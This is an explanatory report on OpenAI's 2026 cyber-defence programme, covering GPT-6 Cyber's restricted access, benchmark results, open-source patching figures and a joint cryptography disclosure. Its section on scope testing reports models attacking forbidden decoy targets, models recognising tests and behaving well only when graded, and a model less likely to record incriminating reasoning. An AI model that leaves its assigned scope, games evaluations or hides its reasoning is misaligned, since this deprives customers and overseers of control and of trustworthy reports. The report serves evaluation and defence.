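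Training may matter more than the credits for a water utility with hardly any security staff. OpenAI started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. An initial group of public agencies and water systems would get Daybreak access, guided training and help deciding which findings to fix first.

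OpenAI had already tried something similar after recent attacks on American water systems, when it offered the affected states and utilities access, technical help and up to $1 million in free credits. According to OpenAI, teams used this support to check their code and settings and to develop and test fixes while the water systems kept running. OpenAI did not report how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

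Other organizations could benefit without joining Daybreak themselves. OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services that used its cyber models.

### GPT-6 Cyber and its access rules

In late September, *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a specialized version of its newest model and a separate product to help customers use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, built from GPT-6 Astra, on 5 November.

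OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, the top level of its Preparedness Framework. Its previous specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had been rated High, so GPT-6 Cyber was the first Critical-rated model in Red. OpenAI first offered it through the API and Codex to a selected group of Red customers, each of which needed a further approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributed the small initial group to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if the wrong people obtained it.

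OpenAI also restricted use of the model to approved networks. This makes a stolen login or API key less useful, because a thief would also need access to one of those networks. It does not stop a dishonest employee who works inside one. OpenAI set up a separate group for organizations that defend critical infrastructure, whose needs differ from those of companies that test other people's systems.

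OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny. The company does not appear to have announced doing so by early December. In practice, Red therefore had two levels during its first months with a Critical model, much as Blue had with Astra.

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), O'Shei, a developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, supported the restriction but doubted that it would help the people who most needed time. O'Shei argued that finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it, so an open release would lead to misuse faster than maintainers could review code. But large companies depend on open-source projects that have no security budget, and those projects will face attackers with similar models once the head start ends. OpenAI's credits for maintainers are only a partial answer, because they will help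 only the projects that OpenAI accepts and that have somebody with time to use them.

### Testing whether the model stays within scope

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to show that a model could be skilled at attacks and still keep to its assigned targets. It presented GPT-6 Cyber as a model that finds and confirms exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Trade reports also emphasized scope. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) put it in the headline, and *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported both stronger exploits and improved boundaries.

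The main evidence is a honeypot test, which includes a tempting decoy outside the agent's assigned task. An agent fails if it goes after the decoy. OpenAI ran the test without the safety instructions it gives the models when customers use them, so the results reflect what the models do by default.

| Model | Runs in which it left its scope | Equivalent per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | 551 |
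| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0 |

GPT-6 Cyber left its scope about 80 times less often than GPT-5.6-Cyber, a difference too large to dismiss as chance. The GPT-5.6-Cyber result is also worrying because OpenAI had been selling that model to Red customers since August, and without safety instructions it went after a forbidden target in about one run in 18.

The gap between the two newer models is harder to interpret because a rate of 0.07% could mean seven failures in 10,000 runs or one in about 1,400. If OpenAI tested each model about 1,400 times, both could have the same underlying failure rate. Even a model that never failed in that many runs might fail about 20 times in 10,000.

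These rates also should not be compared with the 56% that OpenAI reported for Sol in September on the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber is based on Sol, so the difference between 56% and 5.51% probably comes more from the tests than from the models.

A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. If Astra or GPT-6 Cyber suspects that a tempting target is a decoy, customers can learn little from its restraint about what it will do on a real network. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify how the honeypot test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also added that observing no failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings.

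Some violations may also go undetected. In a honeypot test, OpenAI knows where the forbidden targets are and can check whether the agent touched them. A customer has no list of everything an agent might do wrong, so it depends partly on the agent's own account of its work. OpenAI found that Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is built on, is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, which makes that account less useful. A customer running thousands of tasks should therefore plan for a few unreported violations and block the agent's access to other systems instead of relying on the model to avoid them.

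### How much stronger the Red model is

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber was its best model on ExploitGym, but an outside test found no such advantage over Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, run by OpenAI | 32.1% | 42.4%, with Blue access | 48.5% |
| Irregular's challenges | No result reported | 96 of 288 | 90 of 288 |

A research collaboration directed by UC Berkeley developed ExploitGym, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), although Bot Mutiny described it as an OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI runs its own implementation and has changed it since June, so the scores in the table cannot be compared with the ones OpenAI published in June, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5%.

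Small changes in the rules can greatly change the score. In the original study, GPT-5.5's score would have nearly doubled if successes that did not use the intended flaw had counted. Time limits and how an environment is sealed off can also affect the score.

On OpenAI's current version, the specialized training seems to add about six percentage points over Astra in Blue. In tests by Irregular, the outside tester, GPT-6 Cyber solved 31% of 288 challenges and Astra solved 33%, a difference of six challenges that could easily be chance. The two models probably have about the same general skill, though GPT-6 Cyber may be somewhat better at developing exploits for known flaws.

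If so, a Red customer still mainly gains a model that refuses less, and an attacker who got past Astra's safeguards would have a model about as skilled as the one OpenAI gives only to selected members of its strictest tier.

### More findings than fixes

GPT-6 Cyber did much better on real software than its benchmark lead would suggest. In an OpenAI test on known Linux flaws, it reproduced 1,724 and developed working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same supporting software, developed exploits for 166, Bot Mutiny reported. Sol is a general-purpose model that refuses many exploit requests, so part of the gap may come from refusals rather than a difference in skill. A comparison with Astra in Blue would have better shown customers what the specialized model adds.

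The Firefox results are easier to trust because Mozilla, the browser's maker, judged the flaws' severity. GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence and repeatable tests for 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. It also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than previously reported. Mozilla began adding fixes soon after receiving the reports and credited OpenAI in its security notice for Firefox 159, according to a Crypto Briefing article that Bot Mutiny cited. Everyone who updates Firefox gets those fixes, including people who cannot qualify for Red.

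Most open-source projects do not have a paid security team like Mozilla's, which can respond to 81 serious reports. The difference is visible in the results of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's program with Trail of Bits for such projects.

| Stage | Number | Compared with issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found | 1,885 | 100% |
| Patches written | 661 | 35% |
| Fixes accepted by maintainers | 458 | 24% |

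Patch the Planet wrote about one patch for every three issues, and maintainers accepted about one fix for every four issues. The remaining issues may not all be open or dangerous, because one patch can fix several issues, maintainers may write their own repairs, and some issues may be too minor to fix. The program pays experts to remove false reports and prepare patches, so a project that receives raw findings from an AI tool would probably do worse.

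The program loses more findings at the patch-writing stage than at the acceptance stage. Maintainers accepted fixes equal in number to 69% of the patches, which suggests that most patches were usable. Better models could therefore help by preparing more patches, as long as people have time to check them. In September OpenAI published the design of its Defense Factory, in which agents continuously find flaws, confirm them and prepare tested fixes for people to review.

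### The December cryptography findings

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or release their methods, and neither company was willing to share the weaknesses even with its vetted defenders.

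The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, also saw no immediate threat. It confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

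Daybreak works on the assumption that a defender who learns of a flaw can act on it before an attacker does. That is often true of a browser flaw, because one company can write the fix and send it to every user. But a cryptographic algorithm may be built into millions of products from different makers, and replacing it can take years. Telling thousands of approved defenders about a flaw in the algorithm would create many chances for a leak long before most of them could finish replacing it.

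The companies also limited which of their staff could see the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks of this kind. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories. Without knowing which algorithms are weak, security teams can start moving to the newer standards but cannot tell which systems to move first.
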